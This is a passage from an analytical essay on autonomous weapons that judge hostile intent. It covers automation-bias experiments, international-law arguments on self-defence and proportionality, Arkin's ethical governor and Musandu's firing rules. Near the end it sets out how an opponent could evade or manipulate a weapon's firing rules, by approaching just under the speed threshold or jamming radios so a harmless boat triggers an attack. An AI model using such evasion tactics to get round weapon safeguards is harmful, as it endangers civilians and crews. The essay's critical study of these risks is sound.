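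This differs from the calculation above, where a missing indicator can reduce the chance of an attack from 27 per cent to 4 per cent. An officer who has decided that a track is a fighter may instead explain away its steady climb. The officers could still change their threat rating sharply if one of the six main cues was unexpected, but they reacted to particular cues rather than the overall pattern. Other experiments, with US Navy officers and Army Patriot officers, found that the order in which information arrived also affected their judgements, whereas it makes no difference in the calculation.

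The researchers turned these findings into an algorithm that rated each aircraft from 1 (low threat) to 7 (high). For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots added 1.8. The algorithm checked the remaining cues only if any of the six main ones was not as expected. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.708, so the two sets shared about half their variation. The reported significance level suggests that this comparison covered only about ten aircraft.

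The algorithm was meant to model the officers' thinking, and it did so reasonably well. But agreement with officers is a poor test for a machine that might fire. If they all put too much weight on an aircraft's origin, an algorithm that matches them perfectly will do the same. It is encouraging that the algorithm rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones. However, hostile intent depends on what an aircraft is about to do, and an enemy pilot on patrol may not intend to attack.

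Air defence officers also told the researchers that they did not want threat ratings shown as numbers, because they regarded threat as a fuzzy concept and thought a number implied too much precision. They preferred "High", "Medium" and "Low". The objection is fair, because a rating of 6 out of 7 is not a probability and nobody had calibrated it against real attacks. But two captains whose thresholds for firing are 5 and 50 per cent could both call a track "Medium" without discovering that they disagree about whether to fire.

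### Wrong advice from a machine

The Patriot inquiries could not show whether crews had trusted the computer too much or had nothing to check it against. Later experiments address this question more directly. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine *automation bias*, and the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, *algorithm aversion*.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a shoot/don't-shoot experiment in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the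 participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
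| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a wall, and people still changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine displayed its answers in a text box. Participants who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to follow it.

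The instructions were meant to make people careful. Participants saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and learned that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. They showed some reluctance to kill, since those who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their answer than those who had first seen enemies. They seem to have put extra weight on *W* in the formula. This caution reduced the robot's influence, but much of it remained.

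Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks. It had introduced itself as fallible but able to process such images, and participants received no feedback that would have shown them how poor its answers were. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, should change an answer when the two disagree. Their mistake was believing that the robot was any good at the task. Holbrook and colleagues also state that remembering a symbol bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets.

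### Advice that people can check

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task somewhat closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. Most then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested and trained.

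The more reassuring description made people more likely to change their answer, but by less than two percentage points. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it.

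However, switching does not necessarily show automation bias, because someone who accepts a correct suggestion also switches. In practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, the participants identified only about 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, so the results may not apply to a trained operator.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the figures were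 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. The matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour was sensible, but it would make them vulnerable to false assurances that a system was ready.

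The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make missed attacks a serious problem. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a participant's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not rejecting advice. The number of trials in the analysis almost exactly matches the total number of easier trials with an AI adviser, including those in which the two agreed.

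This problem does not invalidate the comparison of wrong advice, which may understate the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets scored 77 per cent in practice against 52 for the public. If those scores are a fair guide, wrong advice overturned about a third of the public's correct answers and about a tenth of the cadets'. Both figures are well below the 58 to 67 per cent of decisions that Holbrook's random robot reversed.

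The most likely reason is that the cadets could check the advice by comparing the aircraft's features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants were relying on their memory of something that had disappeared. This fits the earlier inquiries, in which a human veto was of little use without independent information. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and none of these studies varied only the ability to check.

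Kahn and colleagues suggest that training made the cadets more discerning, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The study also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how automation bias would lead to a missed attack.

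The paper wrongly cites Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the computer's correct identification of an airliner. The computer made no such identification, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

### From the laboratory to combat

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes hostile intent hard to judge. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to identify whose aircraft it was, and those in the drone experiment had to recall which symbol a picture had carried. Neither group had to predict what anyone would do next. TADMUS was much more realistic, with experienced teams, several tracks at once and aircraft that did not answer warnings, but its officers also knew that no missile would hit the ship.

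A less obvious difference is the proportion of targets that are hostile. In the drone experiment, half of the symbols in each round marked enemies. At sea the proportion is unknown but usually tiny, and in the invented example, a change from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 greatly reduced the value of the same evidence. People also learn to expect enemies during trials that contain many of them. Error rates from such experiments therefore cannot be applied to a real ship or checkpoint.

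The kinds of error that the TADMUS researchers saw in the simulator probably also occur in combat, since investigators found or suspected the same mistakes aboard Vincennes. They are likely to be more common in combat, where crews have more to do and more to fear. It is harder to say whether soldiers would follow a machine more readily in combat. They would have less time to check its advice, but they would know more about its past mistakes than participants who had first seen it ten minutes earlier.

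None of these experiments measured how well a modern AI model judges threats. Holbrook's robot could not process images at all, and the "AI algorithm" in the aircraft studies was a label on advice the researchers had arranged in advance. The Navy's algorithm from two decades ago did rate aircraft itself, but it used fixed rules, and the main benchmark for its ratings was officers' opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command has already used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran. Maven combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets, but faster targeting does not show that a system can recognise an attack before it begins.

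A useful test of such a model would measure missed attackers and false alarms separately, and would include a realistic proportion of harmless craft. Overall accuracy can be misleading. In waters where 1 craft in 1,000 is hostile, a machine that never fires is right 99.9 per cent of the time. One that fires on the single indicator in the invented example is right 95 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of the craft it shoots at are harmless. Adding a second model as a check would help only if it made different mistakes. If both models had learned from the same data, their agreement might add little evidence.

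## Legal arguments about autonomous systems that fire first

The American rules of engagement assume that somebody at the scene judges the threat. If an autonomous weapon sinks a speedboat, nobody has judged whether that particular boat is a threat. One person wrote the software, another set its criteria, and a third switched it on, perhaps hours earlier. Lawyers disagree about whether any of those acts can replace that judgement.

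The legal arguments involve two bodies of law. The law on when a state may resort to force applies in peacetime, such as when a destroyer meets a speedboat. Most legal writing on autonomous weapons concerns the law of armed conflict, which governs how the two sides fight once a war has begun. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), found only two earlier papers that seriously addressed the law on resorting to force. He examines when a state may let a machine fire first in a crisis, before either side has attacked. He adopts Webster's strict *Caroline* formula, so he does not defend the broader meaning that the 2005 US rules give to "imminent".

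Leys writes about the rights of states. Corn objects to applying such principles to small units, but that objection is weak for a warship, so Leys's article is a reasonable guide to the destroyer's case.

### Proving that an attack was coming

A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts behind the claim. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2003 in the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States. Leys thinks autonomous weapons will sometimes make proof easier, because their sensors can record more than a person would notice.

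Expendable weapons are an exception. The Israeli Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radars and destroys them by diving into them. Leys imagines Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school to trick a Harpy into firing the first shot. A pilot who detects a missile radar locking on may have a good claim to self-defence. The Harpy might detect the same signal, but the attack would destroy its record, and Israel could not prove its case unless another Israeli unit had also recorded the signal. Leys therefore wants such weapons to transmit their data before they strike.

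Recordings are less useful for proving hostile intent. A log can show that the speedboat approached at 30 knots and ignored every call, but not what the men aboard meant to do. If divers find explosives in the wreck, the state has much of its proof, but if they find only fishing nets, it has nothing beyond the log to support its claim.

Lawyers also dispute whose view of the threat counts. In *Oil Platforms* the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", though some scholars think states keep some discretion in deciding whether an armed attack has occurred. Leys expects autonomous weapons to reduce that discretion. Investigators can ask a soldier what she saw and why she fired, but nobody can reliably get a full explanation from a complex AI system. Leys concludes that judges would have to ask only whether the threat really was instant and overwhelming. Fewer claims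 of self-defence would then succeed, and states would have a reason to build weapons that keep good records. He would still allow some inquiry into people's reasons when they fire on a computer's advice, as the Patriot crews did.

The Vincennes inquiry supports his preference for recorded data, since the ship's tapes disproved the crew's reports of a descent. However, an objective test works best when an attack has already begun. If a weapon sinks the speedboat half a mile out, the judges don't need to know what the machine "believed", but they must still infer, from the same indicators the weapon used, what the boat's crew intended to do next.

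### Mistakes and responsibility

Under an objective test, an honest mistake is no defence, because force must be necessary to respond to an attack and there was no attack. Leys relies on David Linnan, a legal scholar who studied the Flight 655 case and found little support in international law for a defence of mistaken self-defence. The Navy's inquiry accepted that Captain Rogers's belief was honest, but it was judging an officer, whereas an international court would be judging the United States. When an autonomous weapon fires, there may be no officer whose belief can be examined, which makes the state's own liability more important.

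Leys treats Vincennes as a warning about computers, writing that the crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft based on reports from Aegis. That is at most half right, because the false reports that the airliner was descending came from people, not Aegis.

A state might try to avoid liability by arguing that the machine's act was not its own. It could say that somebody hacked the weapon, that the weapon exceeded its authority, or that the manufacturer was to blame. Leys does not say that this argument would succeed, but he expects states to make it, because blaming a fault can help both sides back down. When Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, President Trump suggested that it was a mistake by somebody "loose and stupid". The argument seems weak when a state has deployed a weapon that worked as designed. A government that disowns its machine in a crisis will also find it harder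 to argue later that commanders are responsible for the same machine in wartime.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which a state whose weapon caused unlawful harm would owe victims compensation even if nobody had committed a war crime. The settlement over Flight 655 similarly provided payment without an admission of liability, but it took more than seven years to reach, and two governments had to negotiate it.

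Leys also considers whether a state may respond in self-defence when another state's machine fires first. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court held that sending armed bands into another country can amount to an armed attack, but supplying them with weapons does not. Leys suggests that a machine firing without a direct human order might count as a weapon rather than a fighter, so the victim state would have no right to reply with force. This stretches the judgment a long way, since giving rifles to rebels is very different from sending out one's own armed boat. He also cites the Court's treatment of naval mines, but the passage he quotes from *Oil Platforms* leaves open whether mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

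He accepts that judges may not draw the line so rigidly. As one alternative, he suggests treating a minor attack by a machine like a border skirmish, for which a state is responsible but which does not entitle the other side to use force. That might stop a software fault from starting a war, but it would do little to help a crew the machine was still firing on.

### Whether an uncrewed boat may defend itself

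Suppose the Navy sends an uncrewed patrol boat instead of the destroyer, and the speedboat approaches it with two men aboard. If the patrol boat fires, it may kill both men to protect a vessel with no crew.

The argument for letting the uncrewed boat shoot is that it is part of the state's forces. The SROE definition of a hostile act does not require anyone to be aboard, so a commander on shore or on another ship could claim the boat as part of the unit and defend it like any other part. Leys points out that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by international experts to the law on cyber operations, also assumes that an attack on "property or persons" can be an armed attack. There is also a practical argument that if nobody could use force to protect uncrewed vessels, an opponent could wreck them one after another at little risk.

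The opposing argument is based on proportionality. States use machines partly because losing one matters less than losing a sailor. Leys infers that if an attack threatens only the machine, and returning fire would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. The threshold formula also favours restraint. Failing to recognise an attack does less harm when the boat has no crew, so the boat should need stronger evidence before it fires. Leys suspects that the *Tallinn Manual*'s assumption comes from the law of armed conflict, under which military equipment is a lawful target, and he doubts that the assumption applies in peacetime.

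Heather Roff, who wrote one of the two earlier papers, goes further. She argues that a state can never meet the requirement of proportionality if it defends itself with autonomous weapons, because machines cannot die and the state will be slower to stop fighting. Leys replies that the legal test compares only the force, casualties and damage on each side, and leaves out any later harm that escalation might bring. This answers her general claim, but his reply is weaker on her argument that ordinary law forbids killing people merely to protect property. He says that the laws of armed conflict differ from domestic criminal law, but his article is about a crisis in which no armed conflict has begun. If Corn is right that human rights law and domestic law should govern defensive force by agents of the state, Roff's argument about property is stronger.

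Leys applies his argument to swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another. He proposes that a swarm must absorb the first strike before firing, unless firing is necessary to protect human life. In one example, drones patrolling a disputed border detect a missile radar locking on and calculate that the missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of them. They may take evasive action but may not fire at the missile or its launch site until the missile has exploded. Nobody would expect a human pilot to wait. In another example, the drones must hold fire when a child seems to be pointing a grenade launcher at them.

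It is hard to see why the drones should not shoot down the missile, since that would harm nobody if the debris fell clear of people. Leys's reasons for restraint apply to attacking the launch site, which may have a crew. His rule also depends on a swarm surviving the loss of a few members, whereas a single patrol boat might be destroyed by the first blow. Absorbing a blow proves that an attack has happened, but it puts no life at risk. If proportionality forbade the machine to kill people to protect itself before the blow, Leys needs to explain why it may do so afterwards.

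The two views lead to different orders for the patrol boat on its own. A commander who treats it as a unit to be defended could let it fire as soon as the speedboat showed hostile intent. A commander who thinks it may fire only when lives are at risk would have it warn the men, move away and transmit what it saw, accepting that it might be sunk. In peacetime the second order seems easier to justify, because a government can replace a boat but cannot undo the killing of two fishermen. The case for firing is stronger if losing the boat would endanger people elsewhere, for example if it was guiding ships through a minefield.

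If the same boat were escorting a crewed destroyer from two nautical miles ahead, a speedboat heading for both at 30 knots would reach the escort four minutes before the destroyer. The escort would now have lives to protect, so Leys's exception would allow it to fire first if the speedboat threatened the destroyer's crew. A commander who counts only lives would therefore need to know whether the target was the destroyer or the escort. The speedboat's course would not show this, because the escort is in the way. A commander who treats the escort as a unit would not need to know which vessel was the target.

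This exception could easily leave the rule with no effect, since an escort could treat every approach to itself as an approach to the ship behind it. One way to limit the exception would be to give the escort no more authority than the destroyer's captain would have at that moment. With four minutes left, he could still use the escort to block the speedboat or warn it again. If the men fired on the escort, he would be responding to a hostile act instead of a prediction, and would still have some time to do so. He would have less freedom to wait if the escort was the destroyer's main protection against small boats, because losing it would expose the crew.

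### Who makes the judgement, and when

An autonomous weapon may also need a way to detect whether a war is still going on. Leys imagines a CAPTOR mine that loses contact with its headquarters before a ceasefire and, after it, attacks an enemy warship heading toward the mine, which could wreck the peace talks. He proposes sending such weapons a simple signal that indicates whether hostilities continue. If a weapon received no signal for a set time, perhaps 72 hours, it would fall back to firing only when the *Caroline* standard allowed.

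During the war itself, somebody still has to decide whether each target is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its position in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026. Its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and they need to judge the particular context. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and time that the weapon will be active. Calling the weapon defensive does not remove this duty, because the treaty definition of an attack covers violence "whether in offence or in defence".

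A commander can make such an assessment only if the legal status of the targets is likely to stay the same until the weapon fires. An incoming missile is a military object throughout its flight, but a speedboat that is fishing when the commander switches the weapon on may be attacking ten minutes later. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against objects that become military targets only through their use or purpose. Applying that view to hostile intent would rule out automatic fire at almost any civilian-type craft.

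The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit their targets, duration and area of operation, confine them to places without civilians, and require effective human supervision.

Sari agrees that people remain responsible but thinks the ICRC has the timing wrong. His argument concerns the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, a duty that Sari notes is also part of customary law. He divides the work into four tasks:

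- gathering information about the target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed.

A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When the commander switches on a weapon that will find its own targets, there is no particular object to check yet, so nobody can finish verifying the target at that point.

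Sari thinks this leaves the ICRC with two options. It can insist that people must make all the legal assessments, but that would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Or it can accept that a machine may do part of this work. He favours the second option because nothing in the treaty's wording reserves these tasks for people.

His logic is persuasive, but it narrows the disagreement less than it might seem to. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to targets for which the remaining check is easy. Sari would let the limits depend more on what a machine can do, and he accepts that this varies a great deal. He contrasts the Harpy, which identifies a hostile radar by the same emissions that make it a lawful target, with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that uses image recognition to detect a learned type of target. If a weapon like the SPICE-250 searched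 for its own targets, its reliability would depend on how well appearance corresponded to legal status.

A system that judged hostile intent would rely on an even weaker inference. It would infer an intention from course, speed and radio silence, and then use that intention as evidence of an attack that had not yet happened.

Governments also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that it be more likely than not a lawful target, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, much as the threshold formula does. All these standards concern whether something is a lawful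 target in war, not whether it is about to attack.

International negotiations have not settled who must make the judgement. A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Its draft text of 5 June 2026 requires human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. The text also refers to "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari points out could mean that a person must make the assessment, or just that a person must answer for it.

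Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out US policy. Sari still cited the version of 25 January 2023 in August 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had not replaced it by then. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to the speedboat after the captain has selected it is semi-autonomous, but the weapon would be autonomous if software selected the boat.

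This distinction depends on who selects the target, not why. It therefore puts a gun that recognises a missile by its speed in the same category as a system that predicts what a boat's crew will do. Leys complained that the 2012 version of the directive warned about "unintended engagements" but did not consider the law on starting a war, where a mistaken prediction could do the most harm.

### Missiles in flight and crewed craft

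Defenders of autonomous weapons often point to missile interception. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that the usual definitions of such weapons already cover the guns that most navies use against missiles. It argues that critics misread the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish lawful targets from civilians and other protected people. In the article's view, the rule mainly regulates how people use weapons. Using an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may therefore be unlawful on a particular road without being unlawful everywhere.

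The article argues that in a war between regular armed forces, much of this work is object recognition, such as telling whether something is a tank or a fighter jet. It also rejects the objection that machines cannot read minds. Soldiers who want to surrender must express that intention clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, so their opponents do not have to guess. Machines can recognise such signals.

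That is a good answer for surrender, but not for hostile intent. Under the law, people who surrender must give a signal that both sides recognise. Someone who approaches a warship harmlessly has no equally recognised way to show it, and neither did the pilots of Flight 655. The machine would have to infer an unannounced intention, which is the task the article says soldiers are spared. Recognising the type of craft does not help much, because a speedboat with a bomb aboard may look the same as one without.

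Intercepting a missile avoids most of these difficulties. Somebody has already launched it, so the system is responding to a hostile act, and the missile has nobody aboard. The table compares the positions on missiles and crewed craft. The entries for crewed craft are partly inferences from each work's reasoning, because the works treat that question only in general terms.

| Position | A missile already in flight | A crewed craft that may be about to attack |
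|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Acceptable under strict limits, including supervision | Almost always unacceptable if the craft is civilian in type |
| *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* | Acceptable | Acceptable in war if the craft is recognisably military; the argument does not cover inferring intent |
| Sari | Acceptable in principle | Not excluded in principle, but the system must be able to verify the particular craft |
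| Leys | Acceptable to protect people; a swarm alone must take the hit | Acceptable only against an immediate threat to human life |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the definition of an autonomous weapon | Within the same definition |

The ICRC comes closest to accepting the first case and rejecting the second. Its limit on types of target depends on whether the target is military by its nature, not on whether people are aboard. A crewed enemy warship in wartime is military by its nature, so the limit would not by itself exclude it. The limit does exclude the speedboat, because the boat's legal status depends on what its crew are doing, and that can change after the commander has switched the weapon on.

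A system that may fire only at missiles can still mistake an aircraft for one. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had classified it as a missile, and under a rule that allowed automatic fire at missiles, the computer could have fired without the crew's approval. Leys warns that a battery near a disputed border could start a war by making the same mistake about a neighbour's routine air patrol. Keeping civilians out of the area, as the ICRC recommends, would prevent some of these accidents, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, who were servicemen returning to their own base.

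## Ways to write a defensive permission into a machine

An engineer has to turn a permission to fire into conditions that a computer can test, even if the permission depends on a word such as "imminent", which lawyers can leave open. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that this is worth attempting because robots could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. With US Army funding, his laboratory designed a component for armed robots called an ethical governor, named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

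### Arkin's ethical governor

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the mechanism that releases its weapons. The control software can propose to fire, but the governor tests each proposal first, in five steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and outside intelligence into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
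2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the robot does not fire.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire in the rules for the mission, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire.
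5. It compares weapons and release points to find the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even that harm is too great for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire.

Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. When it found a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, the governor allowed a 500-pound bomb, with a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi.

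In both simulations the soldiers were already identified as enemies, so the drone could attack them for their status without predicting what they would do. To cover hostile intent, an engineer would have to add a statement such as "this craft is about to attack", and the software in the first step would have to determine whether it was true. If that software was wrong, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still allow an attack that sank a fishing boat.

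The fourth step also fits self-defence badly. A commander who sees hostile intent has a duty to defend the unit but can choose how, and may decide to wait. The governor has no category for "may fire". An engineer would have to either write self-defence as an order to fire, which removes the commander's discretion, or leave it out, in which case the robot would never defend anyone.

### Whether a robot needs to shoot first

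Arkin gives several reasons to expect robots to do better than soldiers. The most relevant here is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A commander can sacrifice it, so it does not need a "shoot first, ask-questions later" policy. If a target's identity is unclear, the robot can move closer or look from another angle. His argument fits the threshold formula, which favours restraint when only a machine is at risk.

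This is a good argument for a robot on its own, but it does not cover a robot guarding people. Accepting the robot's destruction does not help them if an attacker gets past it and kills them. Commanders might also be less ready to sacrifice an expensive robot than Arkin assumes.

Arkin also thinks robots can avoid scenario fulfillment, which he suggests contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. A computer would probably not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent, and the ship's own computer did not. But a computer that matched the stray IFF reply to the airliner would have had the same false evidence as the crew. The Patriot computers in 2003 had no expectations in the human sense, and still classified friendly jets as missiles.

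Critics object that robots cannot reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. Arkin replies that soldiers often treat civilians badly, and that a robot only has to do better than they do. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Those who were angry or had seen heavy combat were more likely to mistreat non-combatants.

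These figures support his argument that a robot without anger would commit fewer atrocities. They are much less relevant to wrongful shots at people who seemed to show hostile intent, since many of the soldiers who fired at speeding cars were making honest mistakes that a robot could also make. Arkin himself lists recognising non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining", along with translating the law into a form that a machine can use.

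Another objection is that the governor solves only the easy problem of proportionality, choosing the weapon that will do the least damage, and not the hard one of deciding whether to use lethal force at all. In the convoy simulation, people had already dealt with the hard problem by giving the target an importance level and writing a table of how much damage each level would justify. They made up those values for the demonstration.

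The military seems to have responded cautiously. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon intended to use Arkin's system. An essay in the same magazine argued for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, rather than a ban, and then for introducing them carefully in stages. It also suggested using ethical software to advise human soldiers. Such software would have no power to fire but could alert a captain that an aircraft was climbing. The captain might still trust it too much.

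### The 2014 switching rules

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, thought the governor was too restrictive. Arkin called it a deliberate "bottleneck" for lethal actions, but Musandu argued that it could become a "choke" that blocked many legitimate ones. This is a real risk, because the governor lets the robot fire only under an explicit obligation, and nobody can write one for every situation in advance. Musandu also criticised the governor for not learning from experience.

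In his alternative, the weapon creates a time-stamped record each time it senses a target. The record includes the target's location, behaviour and apparent allegiance, and what else is nearby. Its contents trigger one of 14 switching rules. Some stop an attack, for example when the target surrenders, a ceasefire begins or the weapon detects a fault in its own sensors. Another prompts a human operator to carry out an attack that the rules do not forbid, so Musandu's design has a category for "may fire" that the governor lacks.

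Under Rule 4, a weapon that detects a hostile act attacks the aggressor "or their supporting structures". Attacking the aggressor resembles ordinary self-defence, but the rule would also let a patrol boat fired on by a speedboat attack the jetty the speedboat came from. The SROE would not permit this as self-defence unless the people at the jetty were themselves a threat.

Rule 9, which Musandu calls "Gotcha", covers hostile intent in its broadest form. The weapon identifies a target as hostile from its characteristics and behaviour, then attacks it. Musandu sets no limit on how far off the target's expected attack may be, and does not require the target to have done anything threatening. "Hostile" could therefore mean only that the target looks like an enemy. Montalvo criticised the same shift from judging conduct to judging status in human soldiers.

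Rule 9 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Musandu's paper. He accepts unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, only to restrain or inspect a proposed attack. He writes that letting it start attacks would make the weapon "self-willed". Supervised learning might avoid the contradiction, but he proposes no particular method and tested none of the rules.

Two of his safeguards are still useful. First, if a record triggers more than one rule, the weapon cancels the action, unless it has already carried it out, and waits for another record, so it holds its fire when the evidence is contradictory. Second, a missile heading for someone who seems to be burying a bomb aborts if it detects that the person is a toddler playing marbles. A Patriot missile that could abort in this way might have spared the British Tornado.

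Musandu also warns of "induced attacks", in which somebody tricks or tampers with the weapon so that it fires when it should not. An opponent may be able to do this without hacking the software, by making a harmless craft match the rule for firing.

### What the space and information rules add

Since satellites have no crew, the part of the SROE on space operations may be the closest thing in the American rules to guidance for uncrewed boats. The copy that the Department of Defense released shows three provisions an engineer could adapt.

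Passive protection needs no special authority. Whoever controls a satellite or ground station may always move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it, and the space rules do not limit this. The commander does not have to decide first whether anybody has shown hostile intent.

If a commander uses force, the preferred response has "localized, reversible, temporary effects". Commanders should also limit debris and avoid interfering with others' satellites, such as those another country uses to detect missile launches. These constraints apply only as far as practicable, and the force must still be enough to counter the threat decisively.

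Under the third provision, US forces are to consider carefully, before using force in self-defence, how well they can find out what has happened to their satellites and predict what their weapons would do to others. An operator whose satellite has stopped responding may not know whether an enemy attacked it or a part failed. A similar provision for ships would have required the crew of USS Gettysburg to consider whether their IFF equipment was working before they treated a missing reply as a sign of danger.

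The part on information operations includes the defence of computer networks. Its options include identifying the source of a hostile act and affecting the attacker's systems, and any intermediary systems, "temporarily and minimally". The released copy omits the sentence that sets the conditions for these options, so outsiders cannot tell who may use them or when.

The factors listed in that part also include whether a US action is likely to look like hostile intent to forces that are not hostile. Commanders must send plans for military deception to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs for review if the plans could give that impression. The core definitions ignore this danger, and the rest of the SROE deals mostly with hostile intent shown by others.

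These provisions were written with satellites and computers in mind, and none of them binds the captain of a boat. But they describe a defence that begins with steps that harm nobody, and an uncrewed machine is freer to use those steps than a crewed warship is.

### One patrol boat under four permissions

An uncrewed patrol boat guards a crewed tanker at anchor, staying one nautical mile from it. Over several months, 10,000 small craft approach. Two hundred of them are attackers, the same proportion as in the dangerous waters of the earlier calculation. Of these, 120 carry men with guns or rockets, and the other 80 carry explosives and will ram their target.

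The table shows how four permissions might perform. The figures are invented, and they assume that a shot always stops its target.

| Permission | Attackers not stopped | Harmless craft fired on | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed indicator list | 40 | 196 | None |
| Learned intent score | 20 | 98 | None |
| Hostile acts only | 80 | About 10 | 120 attackers shoot first |
| Staged response, with a human available | About 14 | About 5 | About 78 harmless craft disabled |
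| Staged response, with the radio link jammed | 48 | None | About 78 harmless craft disabled |

**A fixed indicator list.** The patrol boat fires at any craft that comes within half a mile at more than 25 knots without answering the radio. In the example, 80 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of harmless craft meet all three conditions. A list has the advantage that a commander or a court can read it and check whether the software followed it. But the SROE warned commanders not to treat the document's examples of hostile intent in space as a "checklist".

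An opponent who knows the list can send a boat full of explosives at 24 knots, with somebody aboard to answer the radio. He can also induce an attack on a harmless boat by jamming the radio channel so that its crew can't answer.

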